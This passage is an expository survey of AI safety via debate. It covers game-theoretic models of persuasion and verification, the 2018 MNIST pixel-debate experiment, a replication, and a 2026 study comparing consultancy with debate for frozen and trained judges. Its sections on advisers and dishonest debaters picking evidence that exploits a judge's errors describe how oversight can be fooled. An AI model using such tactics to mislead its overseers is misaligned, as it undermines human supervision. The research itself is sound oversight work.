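Random checks are more useful when one piece of evidence means little without the other. Suppose a suspect's lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. Let each witness give one of ten accounts, with all 100 combinations equally likely. If the accounts agree, the lawyer must misreport at least one of them, and a random check catches the lie half the time. The judge is then wrong in 5 cases out of 100 on average, while the best non-random rule is wrong in 9. But if the lawyer has to show that the accounts agree, no rule improves on rejecting the claim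 without hearing it, which is wrong in 10.

With two values and one check, the judge can always keep the error to 1/3 or less. If the claim is true at most 1/3 of the time, the judge can do this by always rejecting it. If it is true more often, fewer than 2/3 of cases are false, and random checks catch at least half of the false ones without rejecting any true claim.

### Why the force of a reply depends on what it answers

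In one example from *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), two debaters argue before the judge over which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday, naming the better channel that day. The right verdict is the channel that was better on at least three of the five days. Both debaters know all five reports, but each may present only reports that favour their own channel, and the judge has time for only two reports in total.

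Each day can go to either channel, so there are 32 possible weeks. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many the judge decides wrongly under different procedures, assuming the debaters play as well as possible.

Suppose only channel A's debater speaks, and the judge decides for A if shown any two reports in its favour. The judge is wrong in the 10 weeks in which A is better on exactly two days. A judge who read two reports at random, and tossed a coin if they disagreed, would also be wrong in 10 of the 32 weeks on average.

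A stricter rule reduces the errors to four. A's debater must show two of the three reports from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or both reports from Thursday and Friday. Any three days include such a pair, so the debater can always win when A is the better channel. When A is better on only two days, the debater wrongly wins with four of the ten possible pairs. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a single speaker produces fewer errors.

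Adding an opponent does not automatically help. Suppose each debater presents one report and the judge counts them. The count is 1–1 in 30 of the 32 weeks, so the judge has to guess in those weeks and is wrong in about 15 of them. If the debaters present their reports at the same time, even the best rule leaves five errors. In ten weeks, neither debater has a report that is sure to win, so each has to guess what the other will present, and the result is no better than a coin toss.

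The best procedure lets channel A's debater speak and channel B's debater reply. It produces only three errors, under this rule:

| A's debater presents | B's debater wins only by answering with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose A's debater presents Monday and B's debater answers with Wednesday. Counting reports gives a tie, since Wednesday is as good a piece of evidence as Tuesday. But B's debater needed Tuesday to win and did not present it, so Tuesday must favour A. Channel A then has two days and needs at least one of Thursday and Friday, which it gets with probability 75%, so the judge should decide for A.

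The same rule makes Monday a losing answer to Wednesday, so whichever of the two is presented first defeats the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule for this game has such a pair of arguments, so a judge who gives each item a fixed weight can't be using an optimal rule.

Kovařík and Carey's test of running a debate in both orders should be used carefully here. Swapping two pieces of evidence can have a large effect even when the procedure as a whole is fairly accurate. If B's debater opened instead, under the mirrored rule, the verdict would change in only 6 of the 32 weeks.

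People seem to interpret replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday was the better reply to Tuesday in the television dispute, and about 69% chose Wednesday. In another question, the debate was about whether education had improved in most capital cities, and the opponent had cited Bangkok. Of 38 students, half chose Manila as the best reply from a list that also included Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. In their expository note *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein observe more generally that debaters often mean more than they literally say.

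These answers show which replies the students expected to persuade, but they don't establish that ordinary listeners reach accurate verdicts. Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments. They also doubt that people would use a rule as intricate as the one in the table, since real rules have to be easy to state. With the five cities, a natural rule would be to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern one, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. That rule produces seven errors. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group produces only four, so hearing a reply helps only if the rule uses it well.

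### Limiting the choice of what to show

A judge can also learn more from a lone speaker by limiting the speaker's choice of what to disclose. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies a party that can disclose only some of its information. It shows that, under certain circumstances, rules limiting the party's choice make its disclosures more informative.

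Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model in which the truth is either high or low with equal probability, and the speaker wants the judge to believe it is high. The speaker sees several signals, each more likely to be right than wrong, and may show one. The best rule puts the signals in a fixed order. If the speaker shows the third, the judge assumes the first and second were low, because otherwise the speaker would have shown one of them.

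Suppose there are three signals, each right 80% of the time. If the speaker may show any signal and the judge ignores which one it was, a high signal raises the judge's belief in "high" to only 67%, because the speaker can find a high signal 49% of the time even when the truth is low. Under the ordered rule, showing a high first signal raises the belief to 80%, showing a high second signal leaves it at 50%, and showing a high third signal lowers it to 20%. The speaker therefore shows the earliest high signal it has.

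On average, the judge gives the wrong answer a probability of 33% with free choice, 27% with the ordered rule, and 32% if the judge always looks at the first signal and the speaker has no choice. Free choice is therefore slightly worse for the judge than no choice. The ordered rule is better than either because the judge can then learn something from the speaker's selection about the signals the speaker passed over.

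### Proving a claim false without proving the truth

The debaters in the television example can only present reports. Glazer and Rubinstein mention that the judge could avoid every error if the debaters could also make claims. Channel A's debater would list three days on which A is better, and B's debater would win only by presenting a report that contradicts the list. If A is better on at least three days, A's debater can give a true list, which no report contradicts. If A is better on two days or fewer, any list of three contains a false entry. The judge reads at most one report and is right in all 32 weeks.

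Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied how much speakers must be able to prove for a judge to reach full and correct conclusions. They looked for rules that work even if the judge knows little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough. Glazer and Rubinstein describe the idea as believing a party unless an opponent refutes its claim. For each false claim the first party might make, the opponent needs only a piece of evidence incompatible with that claim, and doesn't have to prove what is true.

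A rival who knows both values and has no reason to help the worker would also remove the error in the hiring example, much like the opponent who names the flawed record in the archive. The worker would report both values, and the rival would choose which one the employer checks. The employer would still make only one check, but the error would fall from 1/6 with a lone speaker to zero.

### Whether the judge must commit to a rule

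In the hiring example, the employer's rule is good in advance and is still the best one to follow after seeing the evidence. When workers name their better job, the worker probably deserves to be hired if the value is above 2/3 and probably doesn't if it is below 2/3. Other rules might be good in advance but tempt the judge to abandon them once the evidence is in.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove in their 2004 paper that this is true more widely. For any problem with two aspects and a finite number of possible values, there is an optimal rule that the judge would choose to follow without having promised to. They add that the test is fairly weak, because it doesn't restrict what the judge believes after hearing something no speaker was expected to say.

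The best rule for the television debate also works when the judge cannot commit to it in advance. If A's debater presents Monday and B's debater answers with Tuesday, the judge can infer that A's debater had no winning argument, because he would otherwise have used it. This leaves five equally likely possibilities for the other three days, and A is the better channel in only one of them. The judge therefore wants to decide for B, as the rule requires.

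But the same debate has other equilibria, in which everyone also responds as well as possible to everyone else. Glazer and Rubinstein find one of these particularly natural. A's debater presents the earliest day that favours A, and B's debater answers with the next day that favours B, or with the earliest such day if none comes later. The judge draws the correct inferences from this behaviour but still decides seven weeks wrongly, compared with three under the best rule.

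Announcing a rule can therefore help even a judge who would have no reason to break it, because the debaters then know how the judge will read their choices. This matters especially for an ordered rule like the one in Fishman and Hagerty's model, where the order is arbitrary because all the signals are equally informative. A speaker who doesn't know the order can't tell what they would concede by showing the third signal.

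## The first experiments: a judge who sees a few pixels

In the models of Milgrom, and of Glazer and Rubinstein, the judge knows how an interested party chooses what to show, but the judge in the first experiment on AI debate did not know this. Irving and colleagues ran the experiment in 2018 with pictures instead of words because, according to Quanta Magazine, the language models of the time were too weak to test debate.

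The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of small white-on-black images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had to name the digit after seeing only four or six pixels. It was trained on random samples of the non-black pixels in each image. The network received two grids, one marking which pixels were visible and the other giving their brightness. After training, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six, compared with about 10% for guessing.

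Irving and colleagues then froze the judge. Training it further during the debates would have required the true labels, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has those.

### How the debaters play

Both debaters see the whole image. One must argue for the true digit, and the other for a false digit of its choice. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge has seen four or six in total. Neither can misreport a pixel. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score, called a logit, but only the scores for the two debaters' digits count, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

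The debaters choose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. Before each move, the program plays 10,000 trial games from the current position and has the judge score the pixels at the end of each one. It spends more trials on moves that have gone well so far, but it also gives neglected moves a bonus:

bonus = (1/n) × √T / (1 + t)

Here n is the number of non-black pixels in the image, T is the number of trials from this position so far, and t is the number of those trials that began with the given move. With 100 non-black pixels and 2,500 trials, an untried pixel has a bonus of 0.5 and a pixel tried 49 times has a bonus of 0.01. When the trials are over, the program plays the pixel it has tried most often.

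This search only approximates perfect play, since an image with 100 non-black pixels allows about 860 billion sequences of six. But the debaters can query the judge as often as they like about the image under debate, which is a large advantage because it lets them find out exactly how the judge will respond to any set of pixels. The experiment therefore tests whether the truth wins between strong debaters, but not whether training would produce such debaters.

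### Committing to one false digit

Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the dishonest debater does not name a digit in advance. The judge picks whichever of the ten digits scores highest, and any wrong pick is a win for the dishonest debater. The honest debater won this often:

| Pixels | First to move | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
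| 4 | Dishonest debater | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the experiment's best-known result, the judge's accuracy with six pixels rises from 59.4% when the pixels are random to 88.9% in a debate with commitment. With four pixels, it rises from 48.2% to 85.2%.

A made-up position shows why commitment matters so much. The true digit is 4, and the honest debater has the last move. It can reveal pixel A or pixel B, which would lead to these scores from the judge:

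| Last pixel | Score for 4 | Score for 6 | Score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A dishonest debater who has named no digit wins whether the honest debater reveals A or B, because the judge will pick 9 after A and 6 after B. If the dishonest debater has committed to 9, the honest debater reveals B and wins 2 to 1. If it has committed to 6, the honest debater reveals A and wins by the same score. Commitment forces the dishonest debater to defend one lie against every reply, when it could otherwise choose a different lie for each.

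With perfect play, making the dishonest debater commit to a digit never hurts the honest debater. If the dishonest debater can win after committing to a digit, it can also win without committing, by revealing the same pixels.

The averages allow a rough division of the gain between the choice of pixels and commitment. With six pixels, letting the debaters choose them adds 15 percentage points to the judge's 59.4% accuracy with random pixels, and commitment adds another 14.5. With four pixels, choosing adds 11.5 points and commitment adds 25.5. An honest debater who moves first with four pixels and no commitment wins only 51.0% of the time, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

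To find the best lie for a committed debater, the team played nine games per image, one for each false digit, and counted a win for the dishonest debater if any of them succeeded. Nine attempts give that debater more chances to win by luck. If each false digit had a 2% chance of winning through a fluke of the search, at least one would win about 17% of the time, so the team averaged three runs for each false digit. Without this averaging, the honest debater's win rate would be 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four, so the averaging accounts for little of the gain.

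Commitment also reduces the advantage of moving second. Irving and colleagues point out that the second debater can use any winning strategy the first one has by ignoring the latest pixel on each turn. The honest debater wins 14 to 17 percentage points more often when it moves second without commitment, but only about 3 points more often with it. Commitment makes the game look much safer by Kovařík and Carey's test, which reverses the speaking order, although the dishonest debater still wins about one game in nine with six pixels.

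### Which lies succeed

Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. In one of their games, the image shows a 5 and the dishonest debater claims it is a 6. The dishonest debater reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge decides the digit is a 5.

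Successful lies are mostly claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9. A 5 can easily be mistaken for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters may reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is a black pixel where the 8 would have a stroke, but the honest debater is not allowed to show one.

A sceptical judge could partly make up for this. If the image really is an 8, the debater claiming so would want to show ink in the strokes that a 5 lacks, so a debater who never shows any probably has none to show. This judge can't make that inference, because it isn't told who revealed each pixel or what either debater claimed. The claims are used only after the network has produced its ten scores, to select which two to compare.

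The 88.9% is also a result for a naive judge, and a judge that allowed for selection might do better.

Random pixels are also a weak baseline. They show how well the judge does with no help, but a supervisor's realistic alternative to debate is usually a single adviser. Irving and colleagues did not test a single adviser, so their results don't measure how much of the improvement depends on having an opponent. The 2026 experiment in which a judge sees 4 of 36 cells adds this comparison, along with judges that learn to expect selected evidence.

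Even the comparison with random pixels is not entirely fair. When the pixels are fixed, the judge names the true digit exactly when it outscores every false one, so 59.4% is the honest side's win rate against an opponent who picks its lie after seeing the pixels. An opponent who had to pick beforehand would win less often even with random pixels, so some of the gain from commitment would appear without any skilful selection of evidence.

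### A replication, and a stricter measure

A team at the third AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, later rebuilt the game and got similar results. The team also tried ten-pixel debates and varied the debaters' skill, from choosing moves at random to running 100,000 trial games per move. The honest debater won more often when the judge saw more pixels.

Among weak debaters, moving second gave a large advantage, but most of it disappeared once the debaters searched deeply enough. The team suspects the advantage comes mainly from the search method, which works better when fewer moves remain. If so, the gap of 14 to 17 points in the original experiment may partly reflect limited search. But the replication tested its strongest debaters on only 100 images each, so a win rate of around 85% is uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

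The team repeated the game on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. The honest debater won somewhat less often in every setting. A picture of a coat has many more non-black pixels than a picture of a digit, so the debaters had more moves to choose from, and the team thinks this made the game harder.

In both experiments, the win rate describes a debater who has to tell the truth. A debater who can choose its answer will pick whichever one is most likely to win, so the team proposed measuring how often that would be the true one. The calculation has three steps:

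1. For every pair of answers, work out which one wins when both sides argue as well as possible.
2. Treat the choice of answer as a game of its own, and find its equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by choosing differently.
3. Take the probability that a debater names the true answer in that equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, pick one at random.

The team calls the result the truth-promotion likelihood. It can differ greatly from a simple count of wins. If the truth loses only to 8, and 8 defeats every other digit too, both debaters will always name 8. The likelihood is then zero, although the truth wins eight of its nine debates. If 8 instead loses to 3, and both 8 and 3 defeat all the other false digits, then the truth, 8 and 3 form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Debaters will name each a third of the time, so the likelihood is one third.

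The original experiment's method would count both images as losses for the truth, because in each, one false digit beats the true one. This makes it stricter than the new measure on the second image. Measuring the likelihood properly requires debates between all pairs of answers, including pairs of false ones, and the team did not have enough computing power to run them all.

The team used debates to train a second classifier, which saw whole images but never their labels. For each image, this classifier proposed a digit, and a debate followed against an opponent who had not committed to any digit. The classifier learned from its proposal only if that proposal won. Training was stable, and the classifier's accuracy rose clearly above the honest debater's win rate in the same debates, probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out.

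This is weaker evidence for debate than it may seem. The judge had learned from true labels, so the classifier benefited from them indirectly. The debaters were also weak, with only 100 trial games per move. The team notes that debates with random moves would have trained the classifier about as well. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn from the judge's verdicts, but not that skilful argument improved what the classifier learned.

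### Cats, dogs and a single pixel

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version of the game with photographs. The debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and a random draw can decide which of them has to lie. They talk to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Anything they say may be false, but each may reveal one true pixel per game.

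One pixel is enough because the debaters can also make claims about pixels they don't reveal. As under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, the judge can believe such a claim unless the opponent refutes it. Here, the opponent refutes a claim by revealing the pixel. An honest debater could describe hundreds of pixels this way without revealing any.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which the photograph shows a cat:

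1. The honest debater draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye.
2. The dishonest debater can't accept this, so it says that the animal is a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass.
3. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green.
4. The argument continues until the two disagree about one particular pixel and the dishonest debater can't explain it away. The honest debater then reveals it.

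Each false statement has to fit everything the dishonest debater has already said and the parts of the picture its opponent can describe. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest debater usually won. Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from a human weakness that an AI debater might not share. A program could prepare a complete picture of an imaginary dog before the debate and answer every question from it.

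One person who played several times found that rectangles often conveyed more than the revealed pixels did. Cats and dogs have differently shaped faces, so a judge who asks both debaters to mark the eyes and nose can often tell which animal it is. Once the honest debater has marked them, the dishonest one will struggle to win unless it can plausibly place them elsewhere. In one photograph of a cat, the dishonest debater could have marked a patch on the chest as the nose and claimed that the animal was a chocolate Labrador.

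Pupil shape was the feature best suited to a one-pixel check. A debater arguing for a cat marks a tall, narrow pupil, and one arguing for a dog marks a square around a round pupil. Revealing a pixel that lies inside one shape but outside the other can settle the dispute.

Whiskers are also strong evidence of a cat, but they are hard to prove with one pixel, because a pale pixel could be part of a whisker, a white hair or a reflection on dark fur. In one game, the same player argued honestly for a cat by describing its tortoiseshell pattern. Dogs don't have this pattern, but the argument works only if the judge knows that or trusts the debater. A liar could invent a similar rule about breeds, and the judge couldn't disprove it by checking pixels.

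Debaters can also mislead with a pixel they describe accurately. In one game, a debater revealed a dark grey pixel with a brightness of about 64 on a scale from 0 to 255 and called it part of the pupil. The opponent revealed a neighbouring pixel with a brightness of about 8, which showed that the real pupil was much darker. Making debaters state exact brightness values would catch small lies about shade, but in this game the false claim was about what the pixel belonged to.

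In another game, the picture was an ambiguous drawing with large round pupils, a pink triangular nose and pointed ears. One debater thought it was a cat, the other thought it was a dog, and each believed they had been told to lie. Agreeing on the colour of every pixel might not have settled which animal it was.

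## Judges trained to expect selected evidence

The 2026 experiment that shows a judge 4 of an image's 36 cells compares a frozen judge with trained judges. The frozen judge is like the one in the 2018 experiment, while the trained judges keep learning from the evidence the debaters select. The results have not been peer reviewed.

### Four cells out of 36

The experimenters used three collections of small pictures, each with ten classes: the MNIST digits, the Fashion-MNIST clothes, and the CIFAR-10 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They also made a harder version of each collection by whitening it, which gives every class the same average image and the same simple statistics. After whitening, only more complex patterns reveal the class, so a classifier that just adds up weighted pixel values can do no better than guess.

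Each picture has a six-by-six grid, so there are 58,905 ways to choose four cells. Each choice gives the judge one possible view of the picture.

The judge is a small neural network that assigns a probability to each of the ten classes. After training on random views, it identifies the MNIST digit correctly from a random view 60.6% of the time, while a similar network that sees whole images is right 99.2% of the time. To measure how much a good view could help, the experimenters had a perfectly helpful selector show whichever view made the judge most confident in the whole-image network's answer. Four-cell views chosen this way were enough to bring the judge's accuracy within 2.3 percentage points of the whole-image network's on all six datasets.

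In consultancy, the adviser names the class and shows the view that together get the highest probability from the judge, whether or not the class is correct. In debate, the first debater names a class, and the opponent tries to lower the judge's probability for it. Each side chooses two cells, either both in one turn or one at a time, alternating over four turns.

With the frozen judge, the experimenters' program checked every possible line of play, so these results, unlike the 2018 results, don't depend on how well the agents searched.

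### A dial for how hard an agent optimises

A perfect search shows what the strongest possible agents would do. To study weaker ones, the experimenters used quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the top ones. An adviser set to the top 10% would rank all 58,905 views by how well they support its claim and show one of the best 5,890. The adviser is a perfect maximiser if it picks from only the single best view, and it shows a random view if it picks from all of them.

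This limits how often the adviser can exploit a rare mistake by the judge. A top-10% quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to pick any given view as an adviser who picks at random. If one view in 1,000 misleads the judge, the quantilizer will show a misleading view at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser might show one every time.

The dial affects only the choice of cells. The adviser always names the class with the highest average probability over the views it might show, because choosing the class at random would add wrong answers. At the weakest setting, it might show any of the 58,905 views, so it averages over all of them. Debaters who choose their cells at random name the same class. On MNIST, this class is the right digit 93.5% of the time, far more often than the judge is right from a single random view, because the judge's mistakes on different views partly cancel out.

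These weak agents choose their moves partly at random, but they know exactly how random all the later moves will be, so they are not realistic models of weak debaters.

### What a stronger adviser does to a frozen judge

The table gives the frozen judge's accuracy from one random view, then three measures of selection accuracy. The debate results are for four turns.

| Dataset | Judge, one random view | Average over all views | Adviser at full strength | Debate at full strength |
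|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the adviser grows stronger, its answer is correct less often. Between the weakest setting and the strongest, its accuracy falls by between 3.1 points (on ordinary MNIST) and 22.8 points (on whitened MNIST). On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the strongest adviser names the right class less often than the judge does from one random view, even though the adviser sees the whole picture.

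This happens because the adviser has many views to choose from. If the judge is almost certain of some false class on one view in 10,000, a typical picture will contain about six such views. A random choice will rarely pick one of them, but an adviser searching for the judge's highest confidence will find them all and show one, unless some view supports the true class even more strongly. The adviser names whichever class the judge finds most convincing, whether or not it is correct.

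At full strength, debate's selection accuracy is 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than the adviser's, and between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the average over all views. The first debater controls only two of the four cells, so it can't use a view that misleads the judge only when all four cells are exactly right.

But comparing the two at full strength favours debate, because the adviser does best, or nearly best, at its weakest setting. When each method uses its best setting, with both debaters equally strong, debate still leads on all six datasets, but by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Debate's gain over the average of all views is 2.87 points on whitened Fashion-MNIST, 1.9 points on ordinary MNIST, and less than one point on each of the other four datasets.

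The experimenters conclude that the opponent mainly acts as a regulariser, something that keeps an optimiser away from extreme choices. It stops the first debater from reaching the rare views that fool the judge, but adds little to what the judge could achieve without debate. Asking this judge about thousands of random views and averaging the answers would work almost as well.

That alternative works because a few random cells of a picture usually favour the right class. The experimenters warn that this probably doesn't hold in general. Random lines from a book are unlikely to answer a specific question about it, and the average opinion of many people who each read a few random lines could easily be wrong. We can't tell from their experiment how much an opponent would add in such a case.

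On five of the six datasets, the judge's own accuracy first rises as the adviser gets stronger, because more convincing evidence is usually also more informative, and then falls as the adviser starts to find the judge's errors. The peaks come between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. On whitened MNIST, accuracy climbs from 58.0% on random views to a peak of 79.5%, then drops to 72.0% at full strength.

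In debate, strengthening only the opponent makes the first debater's answer slightly more likely to be true but makes the judge less accurate. The first debater usually names the true class, so the opponent is usually casting doubt on a correct answer.

When both methods use their best settings, judges are more accurate with consultancy than with debate on four of the six datasets. The experimenters accept that this comparison may be unfair to debate, because half of the cells in a debate come from someone trying to lower the judge's confidence. They kept the budget equal because a good method should do better with the same amount of information, and they suggest a future test in which the first debater gets three cells and the opponent gets one.

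### Training the judge during the game

The experimenters then trained judges while the games were being played, using a cycle of three steps:

1. The agents find their best play against the current judge.
2. The judge sees the cells they chose and gives each class a probability.
3. The judge learns the true class and adjusts itself slightly towards it.

The agents then face a slightly different judge, and the cycle repeats with new pictures. The judge gradually learns how to interpret four cells that were chosen deliberately. Milgrom's sceptical buyer reaches similar conclusions by reasoning about the salesman's incentives. The agents don't learn and only respond to the current judge, so training can't cycle as two learners adapt to each other. The experimenters report no problems with stability.

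This training uses the true labels, which Irving and colleagues avoided. The experimenters agree that it isn't a realistic way to supervise an AI system, but they use it to find out why debate helps. If the opponent only keeps the judge from making errors, debate's advantage should disappear once the judge has learned to avoid them. If the opponent also lets the judge verify things that no lone adviser could prove, some advantage should remain.

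A complete search at every training step would have taken too long, so the program considered a sample of 1,296 possible plays per picture. For the adviser, these were random views. In a two-turn debate, the program considered 36 pairs of cells for the first debater and 36 replies to each pair. In a four-turn debate, it considered six cells at each turn.

### Three ways to reward the opponent

The experimenters compared three scoring rules. Suppose that after all four cells are visible, the judge assigns probabilities of 50% to the digit 4, 30% to 9, and 20% to 6.

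Under the pure-critic rule, the opponent names no class and only tries to lower the judge's probability for the first debater's class. If the judge gives class 4 a probability of 0.5, a first debater who named 4 scores 0.5, however the judge divides the rest among the other classes. Criticism is easy because the opponent never has to defend an alternative, so the judge may become too doubtful of true answers.

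Under another rule, both debaters name a class before either shows a cell. The first debater scores the probability of its own class minus the probability of its opponent's class, so naming 4 against an opponent who named 9 would score 0.2. But the opponent chooses after hearing the first debater's answer, and if no other class could win, its best move is to name the same class. The score is then zero whatever the judge sees, as in the archive example where the debaters agreed.

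The experimenters propose letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells are visible. If the first debater named 4, the opponent can do no better than name 4 as well, and the score is zero. If the first debater named 9, the opponent names 4 and the first debater loses 0.2. The first debater therefore has to show evidence that puts its class ahead, and the opponent has to show evidence that puts another class ahead.

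The experimenters tested each rule with judges that saw only the cells and with judges that also saw which classes the agents had named. These are the results for MNIST, with two-turn debates:

| Game | Judge accuracy, claims hidden | Selection accuracy, claims hidden | Judge accuracy, claims visible | Selection accuracy, claims visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | not reported | 94.4% | 94.4% |
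| Pure critic | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Both commit first | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Opponent commits last | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

When the claims are hidden, the judge's accuracy is 29 points higher if the opponent commits last than if both debaters commit first, though selection accuracy is almost 6 points lower. The pure critic does better on both measures than an opponent who commits last, but the judge is even more accurate with a lone adviser.

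When the claims are visible, the rules give almost the same results, and the judge's accuracy matches the first debater's in every design. The judge has learned to adopt the first debater's claim nearly every time.

This looks like OpenTrust, the imaginary method in which the judge always believes the AI, except that the first debater here has no tendency to be honest. It names whichever class the judge will rate highest. If the judge gave every claim the same probability, the first debater could name any class. Its answers are mostly true, so the judge must usually give false claims a lower probability than true ones.

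In another experiment, on whitened Fashion-MNIST, the judge gave the adviser's claim an average probability of 77.8%, close to the 76.6% of cases in which the claim was true.

### Whether a trained judge still needs an opponent

No debate design clearly beat consultancy once the judge had received this training. Debate's largest lead in the main experiment was on whitened Fashion-MNIST, where the first debater was right 76.2% of the time in one design and the adviser was right 75.5% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

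The experimenters also tested whether the judges used information about who had revealed each cell, by training control judges on the same kind of selected cells in a shuffled order. With the claims hidden, shuffling lowered the judge's accuracy in the pure-critic game on MNIST from 92.3% to 87.0% over two turns, and from 85.2% to 73.7% over four. But knowing which cells the first debater chose may only have helped the judge infer which digit that debater was supporting. With the claims visible, the control judges did about as well as the others, so the judge apparently learned little from the structure of the argument.

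These results support the experimenters' view that the opponent mainly protects a judge from its own errors, but the adviser's wider choice of evidence weakens the comparison. All the games used 1,296 judge evaluations per picture, but the adviser could choose the best of 1,296 complete views, while the first debater in a two-turn debate could choose among only 36 pairs of cells. A wide choice is valuable when the judge is hard to fool. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, cutting the adviser's search from 1,296 views to 324 lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 73.6%, whereas with a frozen judge, a stronger adviser gave worse answers.

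With the claims visible, two-turn debates beat four-turn debates by 4 to 6 points on MNIST and by 9 to 10 points on whitened Fashion-MNIST, which puzzled the experimenters. The limited search might also explain this result. In the four-turn games with trained judges, each debater considered only six cells at a time, which may have been too few to find good evidence. Against the frozen judge, where the agents searched everything, results for the two lengths never differed by more than about 0.3 points.

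A comparison on CIFAR-10 came closer to equal search, with 144 views for the adviser and 144 possible sequences for the debaters. The two-turn debate reached 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference the experimenters estimate is not statistically significant.

An opponent can also add little on MNIST, because the adviser already names the right digit more than 94% of the time. The experimenters recommend checking whether an adviser who tries only to persuade the judge would give false answers before making any such comparison. If honesty is already the adviser's best strategy, the experiment can't show how well an opponent discourages lying. Whitened Fashion-MNIST is a better test in this respect, because an adviser is right about 75% of the time and a network that sees everything is right 97% of the time.

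The theoretical case for debate suggests that a judge should be able to verify more with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser. For that to happen in this game, the first debater would need to find two cells that keep the judge convinced whatever two cells the opponent adds. The experimenters found no sign that such pairs help a trained judge more than four well-chosen cells do. They don't rule out a different result with more capable judges or more complex pictures.

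The frozen-judge results may still be more relevant to human judges. People have biases, and the experimenters note that training can only partly remove them. If a powerful adviser can exploit the remaining errors, an opponent that prevents this is useful even if it adds nothing for an ideal judge.

### A judge trained on the wrong question

In one version of the experiment, the judge estimated the probability that the first debater's claim was correct, instead of naming the class. It learned from whether the claim was correct. One debater tried to raise the probability and the other tried to lower it.

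The method failed almost completely. With ten of the thirteen judges trained this way, the first debater named the right class 9.8% to 10.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten classes would. The best of the other three reached only 20.4%. The judge's error on its training task fell steadily throughout, so anyone who looked only at that error would have thought the training was going well.

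One likely reason is that a judge can do well at this task without rewarding honesty. If the first debater names classes blindly, 90% of its claims are false. A judge that gives every claim a 10% probability is right on average, but the first debater has no reason to change its behaviour. The judge also learns little from being told that a claim was false, because this doesn't reveal the right class. A judge that has to name the class is told the right one for every picture, whatever the debater claimed.

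The experimenters advise training the judge on exactly what the debate is supposed to produce, which here is a probability for each possible answer. If the judge is a language model that hasn't been trained to judge, they suggest asking it how likely each debater's answer is to be correct, rather than who won. They don't know how to apply their training method to open-ended questions, where nobody can list all the possible answers.

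### One bit of argument per cell

The debaters in this experiment can only reveal cells, while debaters in most proposals can also argue. The experimenters tested a very simple form of argument by letting the debaters attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell they revealed. The symbols had no meaning at first, but the judge could learn to interpret them during training. If the symbols helped, the judge would be using work the debaters had done.

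The experimenters tried this with consultancy, two-turn debate and four-turn debate on two datasets. In all six comparisons, the symbols changed the judge's accuracy by at most about one point. The agents used the symbols and the judge responded to them, but the first debater mostly used its symbols to repeat its claim, which the judge could already see. In the debates, less than 2% of the information in any symbol was about the true class and not already conveyed by the claim.

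This is weak evidence about arguments in ordinary language, whose words already have meanings. The experimenters also can't tell whether their training missed a more useful code.

### A helpful selector, a hostile selector and the option to decline

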